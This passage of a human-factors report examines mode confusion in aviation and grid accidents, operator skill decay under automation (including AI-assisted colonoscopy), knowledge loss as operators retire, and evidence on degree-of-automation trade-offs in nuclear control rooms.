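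A command can also change the mode as a side effect. Before an Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990, the pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because it was that close, the selection also turned on open descent, a mode that cut the engines to idle and kept up the speed by descending steeply. The crew discovered the mode change 10 seconds before impact.

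Cockpit displays often don't show the active mode clearly. In one aircraft, pilots used the same display to enter either a rate or an angle of descent, and 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, 2.5 degrees is only about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who misread the mode could descend four times as fast as intended.

### What airline pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of these pilots agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. The pilots described 28 incidents in which the system changed mode without a command. The researchers also watched 10 crews during 15 training sessions. The crews soon mastered routine tasks but still had trouble with uncommanded mode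 changes late in their training.

The researchers then had 20 pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the thrust levers forward again if a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out this step. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

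Near the end of the flight, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice.

Only 15% of the pilots answered the questionnaire, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. But pilots can't report gaps in their knowledge that they aren't aware of. After the simulation, one commented, "I never knew that I did not know this."

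Earl Wiener had listed the questions pilots most often asked about these systems: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods, who built on his earlier survey, added the question of how the crew had got the system into its current mode. The studies are more than thirty years old, but Barshi, citing work from 1989 to 2024, writes that people in aviation still struggle to supervise automation.

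### Asiana 214

The 2013 accident in Strauch's review happened on 6 July, when a Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco and three passengers died. The pilot flying was a captain new to the 777, with an instructor beside him.

The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down quickly. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the autopilot began a climb instead, because the altitude set in the system was above the aircraft. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that the pilot had set that altitude himself less than a minute earlier, in case they had to abandon the landing. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control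 airspeed.

The cockpit display signaled the new mode for 10 seconds, but none of the three pilots present noticed. At 500 feet the speed was 137 knots, correct for landing but falling rapidly. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. They did not try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet, which was too late.

The pilot believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed, and that it would add power if the aircraft became too slow. The autothrottle did have this low-speed protection, but not in HOLD mode. The crew would have accidentally restored speed control, at 137 knots, if they had turned off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, but they never had both off at once.

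Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have maintained the speed after the pilot overrode it, and KQED reports that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's handling and monitoring, including the pilot's unintended deactivation of speed control. It said the system's complexity and poor descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training contributed. The display showed the airspeed throughout, so the crew could have caught the error without knowing the mode. But they believed the autothrottle was maintaining the speed, which gave them less reason to check, much as reliable automation did in the complacency experiments.

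### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes how the speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed from normal law to alternate law. A control law is the rule that turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. Normal law prevents a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall and lose much of their lift. Alternate law has fewer protections.

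The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within 10 seconds, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The aircraft climbed, stalled and hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the speed readings failed. All 228 people on board died.

This was not mode confusion in the strict sense, because eleven seconds after the failure the other copilot announced that they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law. But the crew did not connect the lost readings with the procedure for unreliable airspeed and never diagnosed the stall. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* distinguishes failing to identify a mode from misunderstanding how the machine behaves in it. The accident fits the second better, although shock may explain as much as misunderstanding. The investigators attributed the pilot's excessive control movements to startle when the autopilot disconnected. In normal law, the same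 movements would probably not have stalled the aircraft.

### The Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011

Power grids also have automatic protection schemes that disconnect lines or generators when a reading crosses a limit. An operator who doesn't know about a scheme will expect the equipment to stay connected.

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a 500-kilovolt line in Arizona disconnected. It had also disconnected as recently as July without causing a wider failure. This time, according to FERC and NERC (2012), power flowing to San Diego overloaded smaller equipment to the north and five lines that ran south past the San Onofre nuclear plant. Some of the overloaded transformers had an emergency rating of 110% of their normal rating, and relays disconnected them at 127%, which left operators little time to act between the two. As more equipment disconnected, the load on the San Onofre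 lines grew.

Engineers had set an automatic scheme, named "Safety Net" (FERC, 2012), to cut San Diego's utility off from Southern California Edison, its neighbour to the north, if the current on the lines between them reached 8,000 amps. The current had risen to 7,800 amps before the final phase, which lasted about 26 seconds. During that phase, the current passed the limit and the scheme separated the two utilities. By then these lines carried all the power flowing into San Diego. The separation also led to the loss of the San Onofre reactors, and San Diego and neighbouring Baja California were blacked out. The whole disturbance lasted 11 minutes and cut power to about 2.7 million customers.

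The *San Diego Blackout Presentation* (2023) states that nobody was monitoring the scheme and that two organisations responsible for the wider grid did not know about it. These were the California Independent System Operator and WECC, which coordinated reliability across the western grid. Operators at the two utilities may have known about the scheme, but FERC and NERC found that the operating limits for the lines had left out its effects, so even an operator who followed those limits could have been misled.

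At 7,800 amps, the current was within 2.5% of the level that would disconnect the lines. Operators might have acted sooner had they known this, though it would have been little use in the last 26 seconds. Generators around San Diego and in Baja California were producing about 1,600 megawatts less than their summer peak, and operators could also have cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. WECC's coordinator issued no orders during the 11 minutes. The hidden scheme was only part of the problem, and FERC and NERC mainly blame poor planning and companies' limited view of conditions on neighbouring networks.

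### Equipment left in the wrong mode

Sometimes a person changes the mode and forgets to change it back, as the MISO analyst did with the state estimator's trigger in 2003. *Mode error*, a short reference entry, attributes the *Torrey Canyon* shipping accident to a crew who assumed the steering was in manual when it was disconnected. The entry gives no supporting evidence, and the MISO case is much better documented.

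An ordinary fault alarm may not help in such cases, because the equipment is running as someone last set it, but a reminder could. If MISO's software had sounded an alert once the trigger had been off for 15 minutes, somebody might have turned it back on before the grid was in serious trouble.

### Modes in learned controllers

The systems in these accidents had modes or rules that engineers had written and could have displayed. The behaviour of such a controller can be written as:

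action = f(readings, mode)

The mode comes from a fixed list. An operator who knows the mode, the readings and the rule can predict the action, at least in principle. A learned controller may have no such list. Its behaviour depends on weights, the numbers set during training:

action = g(readings, weights)

A learned controller with no explicit modes can still behave as if it had them. Suppose one switches in a capacitor on calm days whenever the voltage falls 3% below its target. In training, it also learned to wait when wind output is high, because nearby wind farms usually correct the voltage. An operator who has watched it for a calm month will expect it to act at 3%. On the first windy day, it does nothing at 3%, and the screen still shows "automatic", so the operator can't tell whether it has failed.

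Retraining creates a different problem because it changes the weights. The updated controller might also wait when the wind is only moderate, and the operator's experience with the old version would then be misleading. The closest evidence comes from the Boeing 737 pilots, whose aircraft ran three slightly different versions of the flight management software. They submitted 54 reports of the system rejecting data they had entered, which Sarter and Woods attribute to the different versions. The rejections often happened under time pressure, and some contributed to altitude violations. Those pilots saw an error message, but a retrained controller could accept the same commands as before and respond to them differently without showing one.

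The wording of a request to a language model can have a similar effect. In Shin's radiology test, the narrower request worked like an unlabelled mode switch.

Not all learned controllers change behaviour abruptly, and a conventional controller with hundreds of rules can be just as hard to predict. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that people come to understand an AI system by continuing to interact with it. This is reasonable, but it works best when the system's behaviour stays fairly stable.

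From a version number on the screen, operators could see that the controller had changed, but not how. Engineers could run the old and new versions on the same recorded data and compare their actions. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year. If the versions differed in 0.5% of those decisions, engineers would have about 530 cases to sort into patterns and explain to operators before the update. The comparison would miss any differences that appear only in conditions absent from the recordings.

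### Better displays and training

Sarter and Woods recommend fewer and simpler modes. Where several modes are necessary, they want displays that show what the system has done, what it is doing and what it is likely to do next. They also suggest signalling mode changes by sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are already busy. They did not test these proposals, but their simulator study and the Asiana accident are good evidence against relying on small visual cues, since pilots overlooked an indicator that disappeared and a new label that appeared for 10 seconds.

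Another option is to require a person's consent before the system changes mode. This would prevent silent changes but add work at the busiest moments, and it is impractical for a protection scheme that has to act in seconds.

An alert can also warn about the consequence of a mode instead of the mode itself. After Asiana 214, the NTSB called for a low-speed warning designed for landing because the existing one was meant for cruising flight. Such a warning could help even a crew that was wrong about the mode. For the San Onofre lines, a display could have shown the current beside the limit, such as "7,800 of 8,000 amps", with a note that the lines would disconnect automatically.

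Some evidence suggests that experience helps with routine mode selection. In the simulator study, five of the six trainees entered a new target but forgot to turn on the mode that would follow it, making this mistake nine times in all. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made it, once each. But the two groups differed clearly on only three of the other tasks, and the abandoned takeoff was not one of them. Pilots rarely abandon a takeoff, so ordinary flying gives them little chance to discover gaps in their knowledge.

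Explaining the modes in a classroom may not be enough either. An Asiana ground instructor told investigators that he had warned a class, which included the pilot of flight 214, about the conditions in which the autothrottle would not add power. In the simulator study, three pilots knew how the autothrottle behaved during takeoff but did not use that knowledge when asked how they would stop. Sarter and Woods therefore want pilots to practise moving between modes in realistic situations, including rare ones, and to keep doing so after initial training. For grid operators, that could mean a simulation in which the current on a line slowly rises towards the limit of an automatic scheme and they have to reduce it in time.

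## Loss of skill through disuse and retirement

An operator can learn to handle a rare failure and forget how before it happens. A control room can also lose a skill when the operators who have it retire and their replacements have only watched an automated controller do the job. A refresher course may restore a faded skill, but the replacements need to learn it from the beginning.

### How quickly unused skills fade

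In 1998 Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 articles on skill loss. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reproduces their figures, which measure how far performance changed between the end of training and a later test:

change = (later average − average at end of training) ÷ standard deviation

A change of −1 is large. It means the average person now performs about as well as someone who ranked 84th out of 100 when training ended.

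| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

Arthur and colleagues concluded that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice. The table supports this only loosely, since the loss is smaller after one to three months than after one week. Each row combines different people doing different tasks, so the rows don't show one group forgetting over time. Tatel's text gives the loss after more than a year as 1.40 instead of 1.27. Either figure rests on only three results, which is weak evidence about an operator who last practised restarting a dead grid several years ago.

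Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, with average changes of −1.15 and −0.75. This suggests that diagnosis and planning skills fade faster than hand control, but the mental tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with finding a pipeline fault. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a 2010 analysis limited to workplace-relevant training, found a smaller average change of −0.38 and no clear linear link between skill loss and the length of disuse.

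Tatel then collected a much larger set of studies, all on skills that involve physical movement. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 results. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. If the same is true in a control room, an operator could still act quickly but make more mistakes. However, many people in such studies had only recently learned the task, so an operator with 20 years of daily practice may well forget more slowly.

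### Hand control and diagnosis in airline pilots

Pilots are a closer match for operators, because they keep working while automation does part of the job. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. All had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two still practised this at least sometimes, with both the autopilot and the steering guidance switched off.

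The pilots had mostly kept their ability to fly by hand. With those aids off, they went seriously off course on only 1 of 48 assigned courses during the arrival. They strayed from assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. All but one still remembered how to tune the older radio equipment, but they made errors when they had to work out where they were and what to do next. Four pilots failed to set the correct course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made none of the recorded errors.

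The researchers also disabled the automatic warnings and introduced three instrument faults. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but the researchers saw only 11 check another altimeter, and 12 pilots strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, as on Air France 447, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

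Pilots whose minds wandered more during the simulation made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but the study can't show whether the inattention or the loss of skill came first, and an easily distracted pilot might navigate badly with or without years of automation. The researchers also didn't test these pilots before they began flying automated aircraft, and some of the errors may reflect how hard the tasks are.

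Two German studies found that manual control skills fade too. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers (copilots). The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous month and the first officers 16.6. Each pilot flew an approach by hand after the autopilot failed. Seven captains exceeded the limits allowed in a licensing test, compared with two first officers, although the captains had more than four times as many flying hours.

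The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of practice was not the only difference. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) partly addresses this by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type predicted performance best, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school.

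The American and German results conflict less than they appear to. Casner and colleagues tested 16 volunteers and counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude. The German researchers measured small deviations from the ideal path, and the airline assigned nearly all the pilots in their first study, which kept confident volunteers from dominating the sample. A loss of precision could easily show up in the German tests and not in the American one. The German studies did not test navigation or diagnosis, so they give no reason to think that hand control fades faster than those skills. Most likely, both fade, and the loss of diagnosis and planning skills causes more serious trouble.

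This is a problem for control rooms because grid operators put much less effort into hand control, the subject of Bainbridge's example of overcorrection, than into working out what has happened and choosing a remedy. Operators may also be poor judges of how much skill they have lost. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Gillen in which airline pilots rated their manual flying higher than their simulator performance justified.

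### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the live video. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported that doctors at several Polish centres found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced such software. After the doctors had begun using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it.

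According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. If the patients were comparable, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that relying too much on AI partly caused it.

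The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes between the periods, such as in the mix of patients or how carefully the doctors worked, could have affected the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made a similar point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

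It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. They were still performing colonoscopies, so they were not out of practice in the way that a long-haul pilot who makes few landings is. They may have come to expect the software to point things out and searched the screen less actively when it was off. That would be closer to complacency than to forgetting, and a doctor might recover from it quickly once the software was gone.

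*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

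| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before, but the trial was not precise enough to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the estimated change in the odds of finding a polyp ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a fall of 11% to 47%, so a true fall of around 20% would fit both results. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest polyps, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

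Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss might therefore be temporary. But a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline, even though its 53 doctors also worked both with and without AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, and the others did not change significantly. Ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a small loss.

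The two later studies make a large, lasting loss of skill look less likely. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, reasonably calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

Even a real loss of skill might be worth accepting. Two randomised trials that Sánchez describes found that AI raised detection by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points while it was on. If it also lowered unassisted detection by 6 points, a clinic that gained 9 points would still find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in more than 40% of colonoscopies. For experienced doctors like those in Norway, who gained nothing from the software, any loss would be a net loss. A clinic's AI can be off for a routine patient, but an automated grid controller is most likely to hand over to its operators in an emergency.

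### When practised operators leave

Suppose a control room has 35 operators, one in each year of a 35-year career, and the company installs a controller that takes over the manual work. Each year one operator retires and a newcomer replaces them. After 10 years, 25 of the 35 operators have done the job by hand. After 20 years, 15 have, and after 35 years, none have. The decline is gradual only because the operators' ages are evenly spread. If the company had hired 20 of the 35 within the same five years, most of its manual experience could leave within five years, a few decades later. The average age of the staff would be of little use in predicting this.

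Hiring after the experienced people have left is too late, because operators take years to train. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how to work out the reserve a company needs. Suppose it must always have 10 operators who can work without the controller, it loses 10% of that group each year, and new recruits are not ready until the fourth year. Three years of losses will pass before any help arrives:

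operators needed now = 10 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 13.7

The company needs 14 such operators today, even if it starts training their replacements immediately.

Even a well-run organisation may let its staff's skills decline. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses both people and an automatic checker to find errors. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on keeping people in practice. In their numerical example, an organisation with the best checker finds 99.3% of errors in normal operation but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the weakest checker, it finds 86.8% in normal operation and 75.0% when the checker first fails.

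By those figures, the organisation with the better checker would still miss fewer errors overall unless the checker was unavailable about a fifth of the time. The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because practice costs money. That makes sense if an error during an outage does no more harm than any other, but it is a poor choice for a power grid if the controller tends to fail when the grid is already in trouble. Gan and Gan therefore suggest setting a minimum for how well people must be able to detect errors without the checker. In their example, a 50% minimum adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one.

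### What experienced operators know

An operator who has run one line for decades knows how it behaves in practice, as well as the general behavior described in the equipment manual. At Marshall, someone who knew Line 6B well might have doubted from the start that column separation was causing the alarms, without looking up the line's alarm history or elevation profile.

Much of this knowledge is tacit. People use it in skilled work but have not written it down and may be unable to put it into words. Anderson and colleagues describe operators who recognise a familiar pattern and act on it. These operators can't easily list the rules behind their decisions, and if an interviewer asks for them, they are likely to repeat what the manual already says.

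Researchers who study expert work ask about real events. In one technique, the critical decision method, the interviewer has the expert describe a difficult incident, builds a timeline and goes back over each decision. Suppose a retiring pipeline operator once stopped a line before any alarm sounded. At first she says only that the pressure looked wrong. When the interviewer asks what she expected to see, she explains that after a restart the pressure at the next station usually starts to rise within eight minutes, and that day it was still flat after ten. When he asks what a newcomer would have done, she says they would have waited for the alarm.

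She has now given the interviewer a warning sign, a time limit and a likely mistake, none of which she mentioned at first. Engineers can check the eight minutes against old SCADA readings, and trainers can turn the incident into an exercise. The critical decision method is one form of cognitive task analysis, which also includes watching people work and having them think aloud while they deal with a simulated fault. Observation helps because experts describing their work leave out steps they no longer notice taking.

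Experts can also be wrong. Newcomers trained from a faithful record of how Enbridge's experienced staff worked would have learned to ignore the 10-minute limit on column separation. Interviewers need to ask how an expert knows a shortcut is safe, and engineers need to test the answer.

### AI assistants as a store of experience

An AI assistant that can search a company's logs, procedures and incident reports could keep some of this knowledge available after people retire. Southern California Edison's Orca chatbot already searches telecom manuals. Such an assistant could have shown the Marshall crew the alarm history and elevation profile in seconds. It would be most useful for facts the company has recorded but a busy operator would not think to look for.

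Logs are a poorer source for operators' judgement. They record that an operator closed a valve at 2:14, but seldom why or what else the operator considered, and they may omit a veteran's decision to leave something alone. An assistant would be more useful if the company also gave it transcripts of interviews with the people who made the decisions.

Logs also contain operators' mistakes. A model trained to predict how Enbridge's staff would explain a leak alarm would probably have given "column separation" as the explanation at Marshall too, and thousands of past cases would have seemed to support it. Engineers could reduce this risk by training the model on what later inspections found instead of what the operator believed at the time. Before relying on it, they could also test whether it recognised past accidents from the early readings alone. Those accidents would have to be missing from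 its training data, which is hard to guarantee for famous ones.

Even a very good assistant does not keep its users in practice. Bainbridge argued that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than if they had worked out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking for themselves. She also warned that operators who are used to computer displays may struggle if they lose those displays in an emergency. An assistant that runs on the same computers or communications links as the controller could fail along with it. A company could have trainees commit to their own diagnosis before they see the assistant's. This would slow them down but let them check their reasoning against the experience stored in the assistant.

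### Bainbridge's generational argument

Bainbridge worried that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, a concern that applies even if nobody forgets anything. The first people to monitor an automatic controller had learned how the plant behaves by running it themselves. Their successors start with the controller already running, so they have far fewer chances to try something and see what happens.

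The loss of skill could stay hidden for years, because an operator who can't handle a fault can call someone more senior. At first, the senior person will have run the plant by hand, but eventually it may be someone who has only monitored the controller for longer than the operator has. Bainbridge noted that supervisors also lose the ability to take over if they don't practise.

The studies of pilots are consistent with part of this argument. All 16 pilots in the American experiment had thorough early training in manual flying, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for pilots who get less of it. Their evidence that hand control survives years of automation therefore comes from the generation whose skills Bainbridge thought automated systems relied on.

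The German results count against a simple version of the argument. The long-haul captains had left flight school about 25 years earlier and the first officers less than five, yet the first officers flew more accurately. The captains' training in an earlier era did not make up for their lack of recent practice. But the first officers had also learned to fly by hand, so the results don't show what happens to people who never learn.

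Colonoscopy comes closer to that case, since some doctors now learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI and doctors trained conventionally once both groups were working independently. The AI-trained doctors did better on quality measures, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in ability. The trainees also handled the instrument and examined the bowel themselves while the software made suggestions. They were therefore more like new operators using an advisory system, who get much more practice than those who watch a closed-loop controller.

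To test the argument in control rooms, researchers would have to separate the effect of automation from ordinary experience, because veterans usually outperform newcomers anyway. They could give the same simulated failure, with the controller switched off, to operators in automated control rooms and in similar rooms that still work manually:

generational effect = (veterans − newcomers in automated rooms) − (veterans − newcomers in manual rooms)

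Suppose veterans solve 80% of the faults in both manual and automated control rooms, while newcomers solve 70% in the manual rooms and 55% in the automated ones. The gap between veterans and newcomers is then 10 points in the manual rooms and 25 in the automated ones. If the rooms were otherwise alike, the 15-point difference would be due to how the newcomers learned. The veterans in the automated rooms would need recent manual practice, because any skill they had lost would narrow the gap there and make the effect look smaller.

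Accident reports are a poor substitute for such a test. At Marshall, a junior operator suspected the leak that a veteran ruled out, but one crew can't show how generations differ. Gan and Gan review evidence from aviation and medicine, along with the practice rules for nuclear reactor operators. They conclude that none of it isolates how a change in practice affects people's later ability to find errors unaided. They propose following the same people over time and comparing their work records with their results on repeated tests. A company that already tests its operators on a simulator could begin by recording how each one learned the job and how many hours each has run the system by hand.

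## Nuclear control rooms and the test of higher automation on trained crews

Nuclear plants already have much of what is needed to test higher automation on trained crews. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plant owners to have simulators for operating tests and refresher training, according to *Novices as models of expert operators*. A full-scope simulator reproduces the whole control room and calculates how the plant would respond, so researchers can give a licensed crew a failure that nobody would cause in a real reactor. The Halden project, an international research programme based in Norway, has run a simulator laboratory since 1983. Some of its results challenge the idea that more automation leaves operators less able to take over.

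### From panels to workstations

In an older nuclear control room, each important pump and valve has its own switch and indicator at a fixed place on a long panel. This layout lets people notice problems without being told. An operator who has worked there for years can tell from across the room that a row of lights looks wrong, and the shift supervisor can see a colleague reach for the wrong switch and speak up.

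In a digital control room, each operator sits at a workstation and opens displays on a few screens. The computer can plot how a temperature has changed over the past hour, bring together readings that used to be 20 feet apart, and let one person operate equipment without crossing the room. But a screen shows only part of the plant at a time, so the operator has to know which display to open. Colleagues may be looking at different displays, and it is hard to see from the next desk what someone is about to click. A large overview display on the wall lets the whole crew see some of the same readings again, but only those its designers chose.

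*Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that screens weaken the connection between what operators do and what they can see of the system's state. It proposes physical controls that the automation can also move. For example, the button that connects a generator to the grid could become easier to press as the two come into sync. The design concept has early prototypes but has not yet been shown to work.

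One of their own examples also counts against simply going back to panels. The operators at Three Mile Island had physical switches and walls of indicators, and still misread the state of the reactor. A relief valve had stuck open, but the panel light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it.

### Procedures on a screen

Nuclear operators follow written procedures for most of their work, including emergencies. A standard from the IEEE, a professional engineering association, sorts computer-based procedures into three types. Type 1 displays the text on a screen, much like paper. Type 2 adds live readings beside the steps. Type 3 also adds controls, so the operator can act from the same page. Some systems also carry out a series of steps by themselves.

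A step might require the operator to start a second pump if a tank is less than 40% full. With a paper or Type 1 procedure, the operator has to find the gauge. A Type 2 procedure shows "38%" beside the instruction, and a Type 3 procedure also puts the pump's start button underneath. Types 2 and 3 save the operator from searching, but while searching, the operator might have noticed something wrong on a neighbouring gauge.

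At Idaho National Laboratory, Hall and colleagues (2023) compared the three types on a simplified plant simulator. They randomly assigned 27 people to one type each and had them start up the plant and handle a loss of feedwater (the water that feeds the steam generators). People using Type 2 showed some signs of lower workload and faster completion, and adding controls brought no clear further benefit. Hall and colleagues found no significant difference in situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next), but with only about nine people per type, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

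Chinese researchers compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. People performed better and had a lower mental workload with the more automated versions, but their situation awareness was worse. An operator using these versions finishes the procedure more quickly but knows less about the plant by the end, which would matter most if the procedure were the wrong one.

Digital controls also make new errors possible, such as opening the display for the wrong pump. Risk analysts have had trouble estimating how often such errors happen, because their standard methods date from when control rooms used paper procedures and panels. As of 2019, no method covered every aspect of computer-based procedures, although French researchers had a method for their computerised reactors and Korea's atomic energy institute was developing another.

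### Hybrid rooms

Most control rooms now combine old panels with new computers. In a plant with digital turbine controls but panel-operated emergency cooling, a computer-based procedure can check the turbine readings itself, but someone has to walk to the panel, read the cooling gauge and enter or call out the number. The computer and the panel may also show slightly different values for the same pressure, perhaps because the computer averages several sensors and the gauge uses one. The crew then has to decide whether the difference matters, possibly during an emergency.

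Operators in a hybrid room need to stay practised in two ways of working, one of which they may use only a few times a year. But the old panel can be a valuable backup if the crew can still use it. The pipeline operator at Bellingham lost both his readings and his controls when one computer slowed down, whereas a crew with separately wired gauges and switches could keep going.

### Evidence that more automation makes takeover harder

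Digital equipment makes it easy to automate more of the work, so designers need to know what happens when the automation stops. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes decisions by applying rules. After the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. People kept more awareness when the system left them more control. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness probably fell because people had stopped actively working out what to do and were passively receiving an answer. This explanation resembles Bainbridge's account of working storage.

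Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind in a 2014 meta-analysis. Every experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, but few had reported the size of their effects. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions in each experiment and measured whether the rankings matched, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. If there are no ties:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ total pairs

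Suppose an experiment has low, medium and high automation, and performance after a failure is best with low automation and worst with high. In all three pairs of conditions, performance is worse in the one with more automation, so τ is −1. A τ of zero means no consistent relationship. Conditions that did not differ significantly received tied ranks.

| Measure | Average τ as automation increased |
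|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work and slightly reduced workload, but made failures harder to handle. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

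The trade-off looked much steeper where automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. The six experiments that crossed this boundary averaged +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. The proposed reason is that people who choose actions themselves have to keep thinking about the system, as grid operators do when they look for a remedy.

However, the figure of −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1, both by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin. The other four do not seem to have measured performance after a complete failure. A τ of −1 also shows only that the order was consistent, so the drop in performance might have been small. The boundary is a reasonable place for designers to be careful, but the evidence for it is weak.

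Idaho National Laboratory reported a similar trade-off in an experiment. People controlling the system manually did worse than the automation in normal conditions, but better than people whose automation had failed. The researchers also tested adaptable automation, which lets the operator change how much the machine does, but it did not clearly avoid the problem.

### Eight licensed crews at Halden

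Most of the people in the 2014 meta-analysis were students, and none were licensed nuclear operators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with data from a 2002 experiment in a full-scope simulator at Halden. Each of eight crews of three licensed operators used a computer-based procedure system at four degrees of automation, beginning with manual operation.

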